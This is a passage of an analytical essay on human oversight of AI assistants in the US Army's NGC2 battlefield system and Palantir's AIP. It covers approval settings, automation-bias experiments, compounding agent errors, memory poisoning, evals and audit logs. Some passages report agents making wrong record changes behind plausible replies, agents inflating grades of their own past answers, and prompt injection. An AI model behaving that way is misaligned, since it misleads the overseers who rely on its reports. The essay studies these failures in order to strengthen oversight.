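The open access matters most here, though the reported findings don't mention language models. An assistant running with a soldier's permissions in that prototype could have read everything in it without exceeding those permissions. The missing logs would also have made it hard to find out afterwards what the assistant had retrieved. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* points out that the open access contradicted the Pentagon's zero-trust principles, under which a system keeps checking users after they log in.

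Palantir replied that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." This is consistent with the reports, which attribute the vulnerabilities to third-party applications, but it doesn't settle who should have set up access control and logging for the whole prototype. According to GuruFocus' *Palantir falls on army memo flagging security risks in battlefield system*, Palantir also said its software already held Impact Level 5 and 6 authorizations, which are Pentagon security approvals for cloud services. Such an approval covers a product and can't show that a system built around it restricts what its users can access. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot".

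BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025) reported that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, first described the memo as part of a process of "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities". He then told Reuters that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. He also said the Army might soon let Palantir's federal cloud service, which the prototype relied on, deploy updates faster. A planned exercise went ahead on 15 September, ten days after the memo.

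Garciga's most specific assurance was about vulnerable applications. The reports give much less detail about how the Army closed the gaps in access and logging. GovCIO Media's undated article *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* says the Army is implementing identity management and access control based on users' attributes, which would address the finding about open access. It doesn't say how much of this is in place.

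By August 2026, the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These measures match the memo's complaints about unvetted third-party software. The Army also needs to know which restrictions still apply after one application passes data to another.

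In October 2026, Anduril won a further NGC2 contract with a ceiling of $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). I Corps will be the first of the additional units to receive the system. Many more soldiers, and any model that runs on their behalf, will then depend on the permissions the Army sets.

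## When a human must approve, and how well reviewers catch errors

In Palantir's design, a person decides whether to approve a transfer after it passes the permission checks and submission criteria. This review is the last chance to stop a transfer of 200 batteries from Alder, which passes every automatic check if the builder compared the quantity with stock on hand. But AIP doesn't always require approval, and the reviewer may not see that 90 batteries are reserved.

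### Approval as a setting

In AIP Chatbot Studio, the builder sets each action tool to run either automatically or after confirmation. A reply to AryanThadani02 on Palantir's community forum describes both modes. In manual mode, the chatbot fills in the action's parameters, and the user can change any of them before confirming. In automatic mode, it applies the action based on its instructions and what the user typed. In both modes, it asks for any required information it lacks. The Alder order has a depot, a unit and a quantity, so the chatbot has no reason to ask.

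According to Palantir's undated page *AIP Logic integration with Automate*, a builder can likewise let an automation apply its edits directly or stage them as proposals for a person to review. Palantir advises choosing automatic execution only when the action's "purpose, potential impact, and recovery path justify it", and warns that automatic execution could let a wrong proposal change operational data at scale. The builder has to make that judgement, because the software doesn't assess how serious an action is.

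Palantir's guide to the Ontology calls staging actions for human review "the default case", but it does so in a story about a fictional manufacturer, Onyx, where it compares an agent to a new team member who gradually gets more responsibility. The instructions for automations present staging as the alternative, since a builder configures an automation to stage actions "instead of applying them automatically". Neither passage makes clear which option a new automation starts with. Elsewhere, Palantir writes that agents create proposals "in most patterns", so there may be exceptions.

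Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* (copy of 3 August 2026) goes further and promises "mandatory human oversight mechanisms". One of them is Checkpoints, a feature that makes users justify what they are about to do. Palantir's *Checkpoint types* (copy of 13 June 2026) lists about 60 operations that can trigger one, including logging in, downloading objects as a spreadsheet and merging code. Submitting an action isn't on the list, and the closest entry is uploading an attachment through an action. A customer could therefore require an officer to justify downloading the list of depots, but apparently couldn't require a justification for ordering batteries from them.

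Checkpoints can also require very little. Palantir's *Configure checkpoints* lists ticking a box and typing a response among the options. If the administrator sets no pattern for the typed response, the software accepts anything, even a single full stop.

Approval in AIP is therefore a setting, and several people can change it.

| Who | What they can change | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot builder | The mode of each action tool | Turns confirmation on or off for that chatbot |
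| Editor of an automation | Staged or automatic execution | Turns review on or off for that automation |
| Actions administrator | The action type, including its submission criteria | Can restrict who may submit the action, in any application |

Anyone who edits an automation's effects becomes its owner, and according to Palantir's *Action effects*, the owner must pass the action's submission criteria. A supply officer who is allowed to order transfers could therefore also set the automation to make them without human approval. Palantir's instructions for the two execution modes don't require a second person to agree to this change.

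Administrators have a firmer control, a switch in the action type's security settings that stops Automate from submitting the action at all. Palantir lets only members of an administrators' group create and edit action types. The switch covers only automations, so a chatbot could still run the action in automatic mode.

A builder can make approval harder to remove by putting it in the action types. "Request transfer" could create a transfer with the status "proposed", and a separate "Approve transfer" could send the order to the warehouse. The criteria for "Approve transfer" would let only supply officers run it, and never on their own requests. If no chatbot or AIP Logic function has "Approve transfer" as a tool, and the administrator has blocked it in Automate, a model can't complete an order. An administrator would then have to change an action type to remove the approval, whereas a builder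 could otherwise remove it by changing a chatbot's settings.

### Trying out a change in a scenario

A staged action shows the reviewer one proposed change. To see its consequences, the reviewer needs a scenario, which is a sandbox where people or agents can apply actions on top of the Ontology's data without affecting the live version. Scenarios are still in beta, according to Palantir's *Scenarios [Beta]* (copy of 25 August 2026).

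Suppose a scenario contains the transfer of 200 batteries from Alder, and free stock is a derived property that subtracts both reservations and open transfers. Alder's free stock in the scenario would be

$$260 - 90 - 200 = -30.$$

A reviewer who doesn't know about the reservations can still see that a depot can't have minus 30 batteries. The software also updates the scenario every ten minutes with changes from the main Ontology, so if another unit reserves 40 batteries while the plan is waiting, the figure falls to minus 70.

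Builders can set looser submission criteria inside a scenario than outside it, so that agents can explore plans they have no permission to carry out. A separate merge action, with its own criteria, controls whether the edits reach the main Ontology, so a builder who drops the free-stock condition inside the scenario should include it in the merge criteria. In Workshop, a builder can optionally attach an action to the button that applies a scenario. According to Palantir's *Apply scenarios*, only users who may run that action can then press the button.

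Scenarios also have practical limits. AIP Logic functions don't run on them without help from Palantir's support staff, so the function that drafted the battery order may not work there. According to Palantir's *Use scenarios with OSDK*, outside applications can't use batch actions in a scenario, so a program with 12 planned transfers would have to stage them one at a time.

By default, Palantir's software deletes a saved scenario after 30 days, along with its edits and the object that represents it. Palantir's *Store scenario metadata as objects* nonetheless says that a saved scenario creates a "durable audit trail" of how people reached a decision. If an investigator asks in December why a brigade ran short in October, the rejected alternatives will be gone unless someone changed the default or saved them elsewhere.

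### What the reviewer of the Alder transfer sees

In a chatbot's manual mode, the officer gets a "Request transfer" form with Alder, the brigade and 200 already filled in, and can correct any of them. With a blank form, the officer would have had to find a depot and might have noticed the reservations while looking. With the completed form, the officer only has to check the entries, and none of them looks wrong.

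An automation's page has a tab for proposals, where the reviewer can read why the software created each one and preview the action. One more click opens a log of the model's decision process. If the reviewer accepts a proposal, the action runs immediately.

To notice the problem at Alder, a reviewer would need most of the following.

| Information | Where it is | What it tells the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
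| 90 batteries reserved, next to 260 on hand | Reservations linked to Alder | Only 170 are free |
| The filter the model used | The reasoning panel or decision log | The model searched for stock on hand |
| The original need, 200 by Friday | The officer's message | Reducing the order to 170 leaves the brigade short |
| Free stock at the other depots | Their own records | Alder and Cedar can fill the order together |
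| The date of Alder's count | Alder's record | Whether 260 is still a reasonable figure |

None of this is a parameter of "Request transfer", so a form that shows only the parameters leaves it out. The easiest improvement is probably to add a line beside the quantity field that reads "200 requested, 170 free." A builder who knows enough to add that line could also make the comparison a submission criterion, and the software would then reject the order automatically. The screen is more useful for facts that don't fit a rule, such as who holds the reservation and whether that unit could wait until Monday.

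Chatbots have a "View reasoning" link that opens a panel showing how the model reached its response. Such panels combine records made by ordinary software, such as the query that ran and the result it returned, with text the model wrote, which can be wrong in the same way as the answer. A reviewer in a hurry should read the query's filter first, though it takes training to see that `onHand >= 200` should have been `freeStock >= 200`.

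Access controls can interfere with human review, as with the row policy in the river-crossing example. If the reviewer isn't a planner or supply officer, the software may hide the battalion's reservation of 30 batteries. The list of linked reservations would then add up to 60 instead of 90, and the reviewer would conclude that 200 batteries were free. The customer therefore has to choose reviewers who are allowed to see the relevant records.

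An organization may not be able to choose the reviewer, though. According to Palantir, only the automation's creator can see a pending proposal, and it disappears from view after 24 hours. The storekeeper at Alder, who knows about the reservations, therefore can't review proposals in the proposals tab. A proposal created on Friday evening would disappear on Saturday evening, perhaps before anyone was back at work. The creator may also be a poor judge of the proposal, because someone who believed that stock on hand was the right property when building the automation will probably still believe it when reviewing the result.

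### What record remains afterwards

An action log creates one object for each successful submission. According to Palantir's undated *Action log* page, that object always includes the user, the time, the identifiers of the edited objects and any webhooks the action called. A builder must turn on the log for each action type, and it doesn't cover earlier submissions. An administrator can also require a log for every action that edits a given object type, which is the safer option for transfers.

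A builder can choose to log parameter values and the properties of any object that a user selected as a parameter, even properties the action doesn't change. For "Request transfer", a builder could log Alder's free stock at the moment of submission. An investigator could then see that the software recorded 170 free batteries when the officer approved 200, without having to reconstruct the figure from later data.

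The log's fields leave out several things that matter for judging human review:

- They don't include the model's original draft. If an officer changes 200 to 170, the log can hold 170 but not the 200 that the model proposed.
- They don't distinguish an action the user confirmed from one the chatbot ran automatically.
- Rejected proposals never became successful submissions, so they leave no entry.

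Without these, a customer can't calculate how often reviewers correct the model. Palantir describes feedback on proposals as valuable data that an agent can learn from, but a builder has to store it to use it this way. One way is to give the transfer object separate properties for the proposed and approved quantities, with ordinary code filling in the proposed one.

A separate run history records every call to a language model, with its request and response. In the forum thread *How to trace ontology edits back to AIP Logic Function runs*, a user praises this history and then asks how to find the run behind a particular edit. An investigator who starts with only a wrong transfer would face the same problem.

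### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Researchers divide the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice, as when the officer approves the Alder transfer. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when nobody phones Birch because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that is better than one's own judgement.

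Military history has examples of people trusting automated systems too much and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, at a time when established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

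Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, and preregistered their hypotheses. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They first gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Recording both answers lets researchers distinguish people who were already wrong from people misled by bad advice.

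People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the described competence of the adviser also affected people's answers. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because the personnel who identify aircraft are relatively junior. But survey participants aren't under pressure from a waiting commander or an approaching aircraft.

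For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues tested people closer to the job. In May 2025 they gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were similar in age and education. They hypothesised that cadets might either over-rely on AI because military work rewards speed, or rely on it less because their training covers the technology and its limits. The results favoured the second hypothesis, and the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's.

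This evidence is encouraging but limited. Of the 529 cadets the researchers contacted, 236 took part, in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The survey took a median of 12 minutes. The public had answered by mid-2023, nearly two years before the cadets, so some of the difference may come from the experience people gained with chatbots in that time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the difference.

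Experiments with language models suggest that some training isn't enough for reviewers to catch errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. If the planted errors didn't affect the three sound cases, they lowered scores on the other three by roughly 23 points. The doctors could ignore the advice and look things up elsewhere, which is about as much freedom as the officer has with a completed form.

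**Expertise** helps, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced about 45%. An experienced storekeeper would probably also catch more bad transfers than a new supply officer, but still miss many.

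**Explanations** can make people rely more on a language model's answers, even when the answers are wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect from an experiment where 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. For AIP, this supports giving reviewers links to records rather than a paragraph in which the model justifies its choice. But a link to Alder's stock record would only confirm the 260. The reviewer needs a link to the reservations, which the model never consulted.

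Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A rushed officer might therefore approve no more bad orders than an unhurried one, but make larger errors when the software is wrong.

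**Volume** matters partly because errors are usually rare when there are many proposals to review, and people often miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues tested this with a simulated baggage check. People missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching images is different from reading proposals, but reviewers of a good model are in a similar position because most of the transfers they see are correct.

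Reviewers may therefore do a worse job of checking better models. An officer who has approved 300 good transfers has reason to think that reading the next one closely is a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

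None of these experiments used AIP, and most tested medical or visual judgements rather than stock orders. A customer can measure its own reviewers by mixing deliberately wrong proposals into the real ones, as airport security does with images of weapons. The software must block any planted proposal that a reviewer accepts. The test also needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the observed rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. With 140 caught out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 64% to 76%.

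### When review is worth having

The best reason for human review is that people know things that aren't in the data. The storekeeper at Birch knows that two pallets went to the field hospital, which no automatic check on the record of 240 can reveal. A reviewer would learn this by phoning Birch, but would add almost nothing by comparing the form with the same record, however carefully.

A reviewer can also recognise an action that nobody requested. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection. An officer who asked about stock levels and gets a form for moving 100 batteries can easily see a reason to reject it. In an overnight automation, the reviewer made no request to compare the action with, so an unwanted transfer looks much like a legitimate one.

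The case against review is strongest for small, reversible actions that software does well. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to reduce performance when the AI alone outperformed the person, and to improve it when the person alone outperformed the AI. A reviewer who overrules a good model can therefore introduce errors, and one who spends the morning on routine transfers has less attention left for the unusual ones.

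A rough calculation can separate the cases. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposal is wrong, $c$ the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches, and $L$ the cost of a wrong action. Reviewing takes time $r$, and the reviewer wrongly rejects a share $f$ of good proposals at a cost of $D$ each. Review is worth its cost if

$$p\,c\,L > r + (1-p)\,f\,D.$$

Suppose that 1% of proposals are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of those, a review takes two minutes, and 2% of good proposals are delayed by an hour. The right-hand side comes to about 3.2 minutes. If a wrong transfer between bases takes 40 hours of work to put right, the left-hand side is 16.8 minutes, and review is clearly worthwhile. If the transfer moves ten batteries between two shelves in one depot and takes an hour to reverse, the left-hand side is 25 seconds, so the customer should let it run without review. No value of $L$ is sensible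 for an error that could kill someone, so approval of military targets needs a different justification.

The value of $p$ has to come from tests, and small tests can't support much confidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a customer needs about 300 consecutive correct results, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. The result applies only to the set-up tested, because a new model, a changed prompt or a chatbot tool that picks up the latest version of a function could alter $p$ without anyone changing the approval setting. Onyx can widen or narrow its agents' freedom as conditions change. A sensible policy would narrow it automatically, so that review returns whenever one of these parts changes.

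### Approval as a way of shifting blame

Some critics argue that human approval can be worse than useless. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest an automated system, who takes the blame when it fails even if they had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a collision, but Elish argues that this person protects the technology. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) draws on accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

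AIP's records would make this easy. The action log for the Alder transfer records the officer who pressed the button, but not the builder who gave the query tool the wrong property, the administrator who wrote the loose criterion, or an image of the screen. Palantir says its standard audit logging attributes every operation by the building agent AI FDE to the user "exactly as it would for manual actions". A separate session log can show what the agent did, but only the user who created the session can open it.

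Kahn and colleagues place more of the responsibility on people, and regard automation bias as mainly a matter of human factors and training. They write that people who blame the software are usually blaming it for a human error, unless standard procedures tell operators to follow its recommendations without thinking. They are partly right, because an officer who never reads the forms has done something wrong. Logging people's names can also make them more careful, and an army needs to know who ordered what.

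But an unwritten procedure can have the same effect as a written one. If an officer has an hour a day to clear 200 proposals, each one gets 18 seconds, which isn't enough time to open Alder's reservations. Whoever set that workload decided that nobody would check, even though every transfer will carry an officer's approval. Before blaming the officer, an investigator should find out whether the 90 reserved batteries were on the screen, how long the form was open, and what happened to the last person who refused a transfer and held up a delivery.

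## How errors build up over several steps, and how they are found and undone

Whether it pays to review transfers depends on how often the proposals are wrong. A model that rarely errs at any one step can still produce many wrong proposals, because it takes several steps to reach one. For the battery order, an assistant might do the following:

1. Take the item, quantity and deadline from the officer's message.
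2. Choose which object types to query.
3. Write the filter.
4. Read the results.
5. Work out which depots can fill the order together.
6. Fill in "Request transfer".

If each of $n$ independent steps is right with probability $p$, and one wrong step spoils the result, the whole chain is right with probability $p^n$. Six steps at 95% give

$$0.95^6 \approx 0.735,$$

so about 26.5% of proposals are wrong. If reviewers catch half of those, 13.2% of all requests still go through wrong, or about 66 of 500 a day. If they catch 90%, about 13 do.

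| Chain | Proposals right | Wrong per 500 | Left if reviewers catch half | Left if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 95% | 73.5% | 132 | 66 | 13 |
| Three steps at 95% | 85.7% | 71 | 36 | 7 |
| Six steps at 99% | 94.1% | 29 | 15 | 3 |

Long chains often fail even when each step is reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same formula to steps that are right 99% of the time, and gets 90.4% success over ten steps but 36.6% over 100.

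### Why real steps are not independent

Errors at different steps are not always independent, because one mistake can cause others. At Alder, a model that confuses stock on hand with free stock writes the wrong filter, reads 260 as enough and requests the wrong transfer. If each of six steps goes wrong on 5% of requests, 95% of the proposals are right when all the errors fall on the same requests, but only 70% are right when no two errors fall on the same request.

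*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compared the formula's predictions with results on real chains of requests to software. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20 segments, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier results that later segments needed. The researchers think the rest is probably genuine competence.

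Other evidence shows that one error makes further errors more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same tasks in which a departure from the expected sequence of calls raised the chance of another on the next call by 22.7 percentage points. In another 2,518 runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Task difficulty may explain some of the pattern in those 2,518 runs, since hard tasks cause both the first mistake and the later ones.

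So $p^n$ is useful as a warning that longer chains fail more often, but it poorly predicts how often a particular application will fail. The reviewer's errors aren't independent of the earlier steps either. A reviewer might catch nearly every transfer to the wrong town but almost none that confuse the two kinds of stock, because the screen shows the same 260 that the model relied on. An average catch rate of 50% would hide this difference.

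### How often agents finish business tasks

Several 2026 benchmarks test agents on simulated office work, and some repeat the tests to see whether an agent that succeeds once succeeds every time. The middle column below shows the results expected if the attempts were independent.

| Test | One attempt | All attempts, if independent | All attempts, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BizAgentBench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol, three runs | 61.3% | 23.0% | 40.0% |
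| *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash, three runs | 85.5% | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Opus 4.6, ten versions of each task | 78.7% | 9.1% | 40.6% |

In all three tests the failures cluster, so an agent handles some tasks dependably and keeps failing others. A customer can therefore find the dependable tasks and automate only those. The third test is closest to a supply desk, where the same kind of transfer recurs with different depots, because it keeps the operation fixed and changes the records. An agent that scored 78.7% got all ten versions right for fewer than half of the task types.

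Average scores also don't show differences between kinds of work. On CRM-Agent-Bench, the 16 models averaged 90% on onboarding and 56% on customer support. Gemini passed 480 of the 555 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 individual results changed between them.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on BizAgentBench, 64.0%, and only 4% of its runs broke a rule about how to do the work or what to leave alone. Its other failures were mostly tasks it didn't complete, which are easier to notice. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found a worse kind of failure in its simulated workflows, where many failures were incorrect changes to records accompanied by a plausible reply. None of these benchmarks ran on AIP.

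### Taking steps away from the model

A builder can reduce the number of uncertain steps by giving some of them to ordinary software, which Palantir's *AIP Logic FAQ* recommends whenever possible. For the battery order, a function that finds the right combination of depots could replace the middle four steps, and AIP Logic's "Apply action" block could then fill in the transfer without a model. Only the first step, reading the officer's message, would remain uncertain. If the model gets that step right 95% of the time, 25 of 500 proposals would be wrong instead of 132.

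The calculator tool prevents fewer errors, because the model still decides which numbers to enter. Typed outputs prevent fewer still. If the quantity must be a whole number, the software can reject "a couple of hundred" but will accept 20, even if 20 is wrong. Palantir also suggests splitting a long prompt into several blocks, each receiving only the data the builder passes to it. This keeps irrelevant material away from the model but adds a step.

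AIP Logic sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0 by default. This makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate, so a model that picks the wrong stock property for one order will probably pick it again for the next.

Software errors are even more regular. A function that leaves out reservations is wrong on every order where they matter. But developers can test it fully before release, and one correction fixes every later order.

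Evidence for the general approach is mixed. In *Less Is More* (2026), a test of chatbots for analysing program code, a model that freely chose its tools got 25.0% of results right, against 58.3% for one of the alternatives. It solved no task that the alternative couldn't. The researchers point to compounding errors but didn't isolate their effect, and their example of 90% accuracy per step over 4.8 steps gives roughly 59% overall, far above 25%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task as finely as possible and has a model handle one tiny step at a time, which requires a task that people know how to divide up.

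Restricting an agent to ready-made tools limits unauthorised changes, but the agent may be unable to do the job if the builder supplies the wrong tools. In the enterprise automation study, agents that worked through tools never completed all ten versions of any task type, with any of the four models tested.

### When an accepted answer becomes a fact

An approved transfer moves batteries and also becomes an object that later assistants can query, just as a model's reading of a storekeeper's message can become a stock count. Palantir calls the record of a choice, including the options considered and the consequences, "decision data". It proposes using this data to refine agents' memory, distil principles for their prompts and fine-tune models (train them further on the customer's own examples).

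The AIP Logic FAQ describes a simple version. Each time a model makes a recommendation, the application stores a "Suggestion" object with the recommendation, the model's reasoning, the human feedback and the correct decision as verified by a person. Before its next recommendation, the model searches for similar cases and takes their feedback into account. If an officer rejects Alder and writes "90 are reserved", the next assistant can find out about the reservation, which no stock count shows.

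But an officer who approves Alder by mistake creates a false example that a human has endorsed. In the six-step chain, if reviewers catch half the errors, about 368 correct and 66 wrong proposals pass each day. If the application stores only approved proposals as examples, 15% of its examples are wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, about 3.5% are wrong.

Experiments on agent memory show that this can make agents perform worse. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that wrong records often enter an agent's memory even when people inspect its work. When the researchers added errors to a driving agent's starting memory, its performance dropped quickly within 500 runs. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a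 stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of cases. In others it was sound but didn't apply to the task, such as a rule about radio batteries that an assistant extends to truck batteries.

Distilled principles carry a further risk, which *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls error reproduction. A faulty principle affects what an agent does, and the next round of principles draws on the resulting experience. Deleting the original principle would then leave the later ones based on it in place. Fine-tuning is even harder to reverse, because nobody can remove one bad transfer from a trained model. The customer would have to return to an earlier model or retrain without that example.

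If no person reviews a model's output, it may be checked only against the model's own opinion. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that grade their own past answers and then rely on the ones they graded well. Palantir's pattern avoids this as long as people provide the feedback. A customer who later switches an action to automatic execution would need another source for the "verified" decision.

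Stored errors do much less damage when the original evidence is kept. For *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted errors in the memory of a small open model during long conversations, and 80% of the altered values were still there at the end. The errors raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points if no other evidence was available, but by only 10 if another record or image still supported the right answer. When the model was asked to find the fault without being told the answer was wrong, it saw no problem in two-thirds of these cases. When it was told, it mostly blamed the step that produced the answer, because the stored value appeared to support that answer. These results are a further reason to store the source with any value a model extracts. The application should also store what happened afterwards, such as how many batteries the brigade received, because approval of a plan doesn't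 show that it worked.

### Tests before release

AIP Evals is Palantir's tool for testing functions that use language models. A builder can write test cases with expected answers, generate them from existing objects or convert past runs into tests. The software runs the function on each case and applies evaluators, which can check for an exact match, a number within a range or a condition that another language model judges. A case fails if any check fails in any run.

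Palantir's *Run an evaluation suite* recommends at least three runs per case for functions that use language models. That is enough to reveal frequent failures but not occasional ones. If a function gets a case wrong one time in ten, the chance that three runs expose it is

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%.$$

It takes 29 runs to reach 95%, and the software allows up to 100. Repeating one case also can't show what happens with a different depot, so testing varied cases is usually more useful than running the same one again.

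The tests can't detect an error that the expected answers share. If a builder generates cases from the depot objects, the expected figure for Birch is 240, and a function that returns 240 passes. Palantir's *[Guide] Writing Effective Evals*, a forum post by Palantir engineers, therefore advises having domain experts define what "correct" means and testing any language model used as a judge. The guide describes recall for a search as the number of relevant results compared with all results returned, but that measure is normally called precision. A search that finds only Alder would score 100% on it despite missing Cedar. Recall compares the relevant results found with all the relevant records that exist.

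Tests of changes to records take more work than tests of answers. AIP Evals runs functions that edit records in a simulated copy of the Ontology, so a test leaves the real records unchanged. But according to Palantir's *Evaluation functions and Ontology edits*, builders of AIP Logic functions have to write code to check the edits or expose intermediate values. A builder in a hurry might test only the reply, which can look right even when the record is wrong. Chatbots can be tested only with the tester's own permissions, and the results disappear after 24 hours, except for the run's name and similar details. A team that wants to compare this month's chatbot with last month's has to save the results itself.

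Foundry has two other ways to try out a change. One is a branch, where a builder can run the tests on a new version of a function before merging it. The other is a simulation of a single action, either in a scenario or in a "test run" of the action type. All of these use the recorded data, so errors in that data carry over to the results. A scenario that moves 200 batteries from Birch shows 40 left, when the shelf would really be 80 short. A scenario also can't rerun last Tuesday's decision on last Tuesday's data, because the software keeps updating the scenario from the live Ontology.

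A test run can have real effects. According to Palantir's *Test run*, it doesn't apply edits to objects, but it does make the outside calls needed to work out the result, including writeback webhooks. A builder who tests "Request transfer" could therefore send the warehouse an actual order. The software lists the calls and asks for confirmation first, but it is safer to point the webhook at a test system.

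### What the logs can show afterwards

Once an application is live, Foundry counts successes and failures for each function. A success means the software finished without an error, so a transfer of 200 batteries from Alder that passes every check counts as one. The logs record much more, but they are spread over several features with different gaps.

| Record | What an investigator can learn | Main gap |
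|---|---|---|
| Run history and traces | The prompt, tool calls and model output of one run | Limited retention and access |
| Action log | Who submitted an action, when, and whether someone reverted it | Changes made outside action types |
| Edit history | Every direct edit to an object since a builder turned it on | Changes that arrive through a pipeline |
| Audit logs | Who did what, when and where in Foundry | Most activity by service accounts, in an organisation's own export |

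Log retention matters because wrong records can go unnoticed for a long time. Palantir's *AIP observability* gives 30 days of run history, while its *AIP Logic metrics* gives seven. After that, the prompt behind a wrong edit is gone unless the customer exported the logs. Palantir's *Edit History* describes the record of edits as an "immutable audit trail" that end users can't delete. But according to *Enable user edit history*, turning the feature off permanently deletes the history for that object type, so an administrator can still erase it.

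Access to logs is another obstacle. According to Palantir's *Log permissions*, an administrator has to choose the markings for logs by hand, and the software doesn't carry them over from the data. Palantir's overview of the Ontology contradicts this, claiming that data markings govern access to the logs as well as the data. A trace of the supply officer's conversation could include the date of the river crossing. If the administrator opens the logs without a marking, every engineer who can edit the function may read the trace. If the logs stay closed, engineers can see only their own runs, for 24 hours. On systems with classification controls, they can't see even those.

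"Decision lineage" is Palantir's term for the trail showing when someone made a decision, which version of the data they used and which application they made it through. For Birch, a complete lineage would trace the transfer to the figure of 240, and that figure to the nine-day-old count. It would confirm that the assistant used the current record, but the storekeeper would have to confirm whether 240 batteries were on the shelf.

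Lineage is more useful once somebody knows about an error, because it can help find other decisions that relied on the same figure, but even this takes preparation. Besides the user who couldn't trace a wrong object back to the run that caused it, another forum user, in *Working with Object Edit History*, needed to find every edit by one person and every recent change to one object type. The standard display covers one object at a time. Palantir offers an interface that returns the edits for a whole object type, but it is a preview that may change or disappear. For transfers, a builder could avoid searching the edit history by storing the identifier of the model's run on each transfer object.

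### What undoing an action undoes

Foundry's undo button appears only in the message that confirms a successful action, according to Palantir's *Revert or undo actions*. Only the person who submitted the action can undo it, and the undo fails if anyone has since edited the object, even a different property. The button is useful for mistakes the officer notices at once, such as picking Alder instead of Cedar from a list.

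Most errors surface later, such as when the brigade finds on Friday that it is short, or the unit with the reservation arrives at Alder and finds its batteries gone. By then, someone has to correct each wrong value with a further edit, and the earlier rule about edits that override the source also applies to these corrections. An administrator can instead discard every user edit to an object type, but that would also erase the good corrections. Deletions are harder to undo because, once the message has gone, the remaining options are to discard all edits or to build a new object type and copy the wanted data across.

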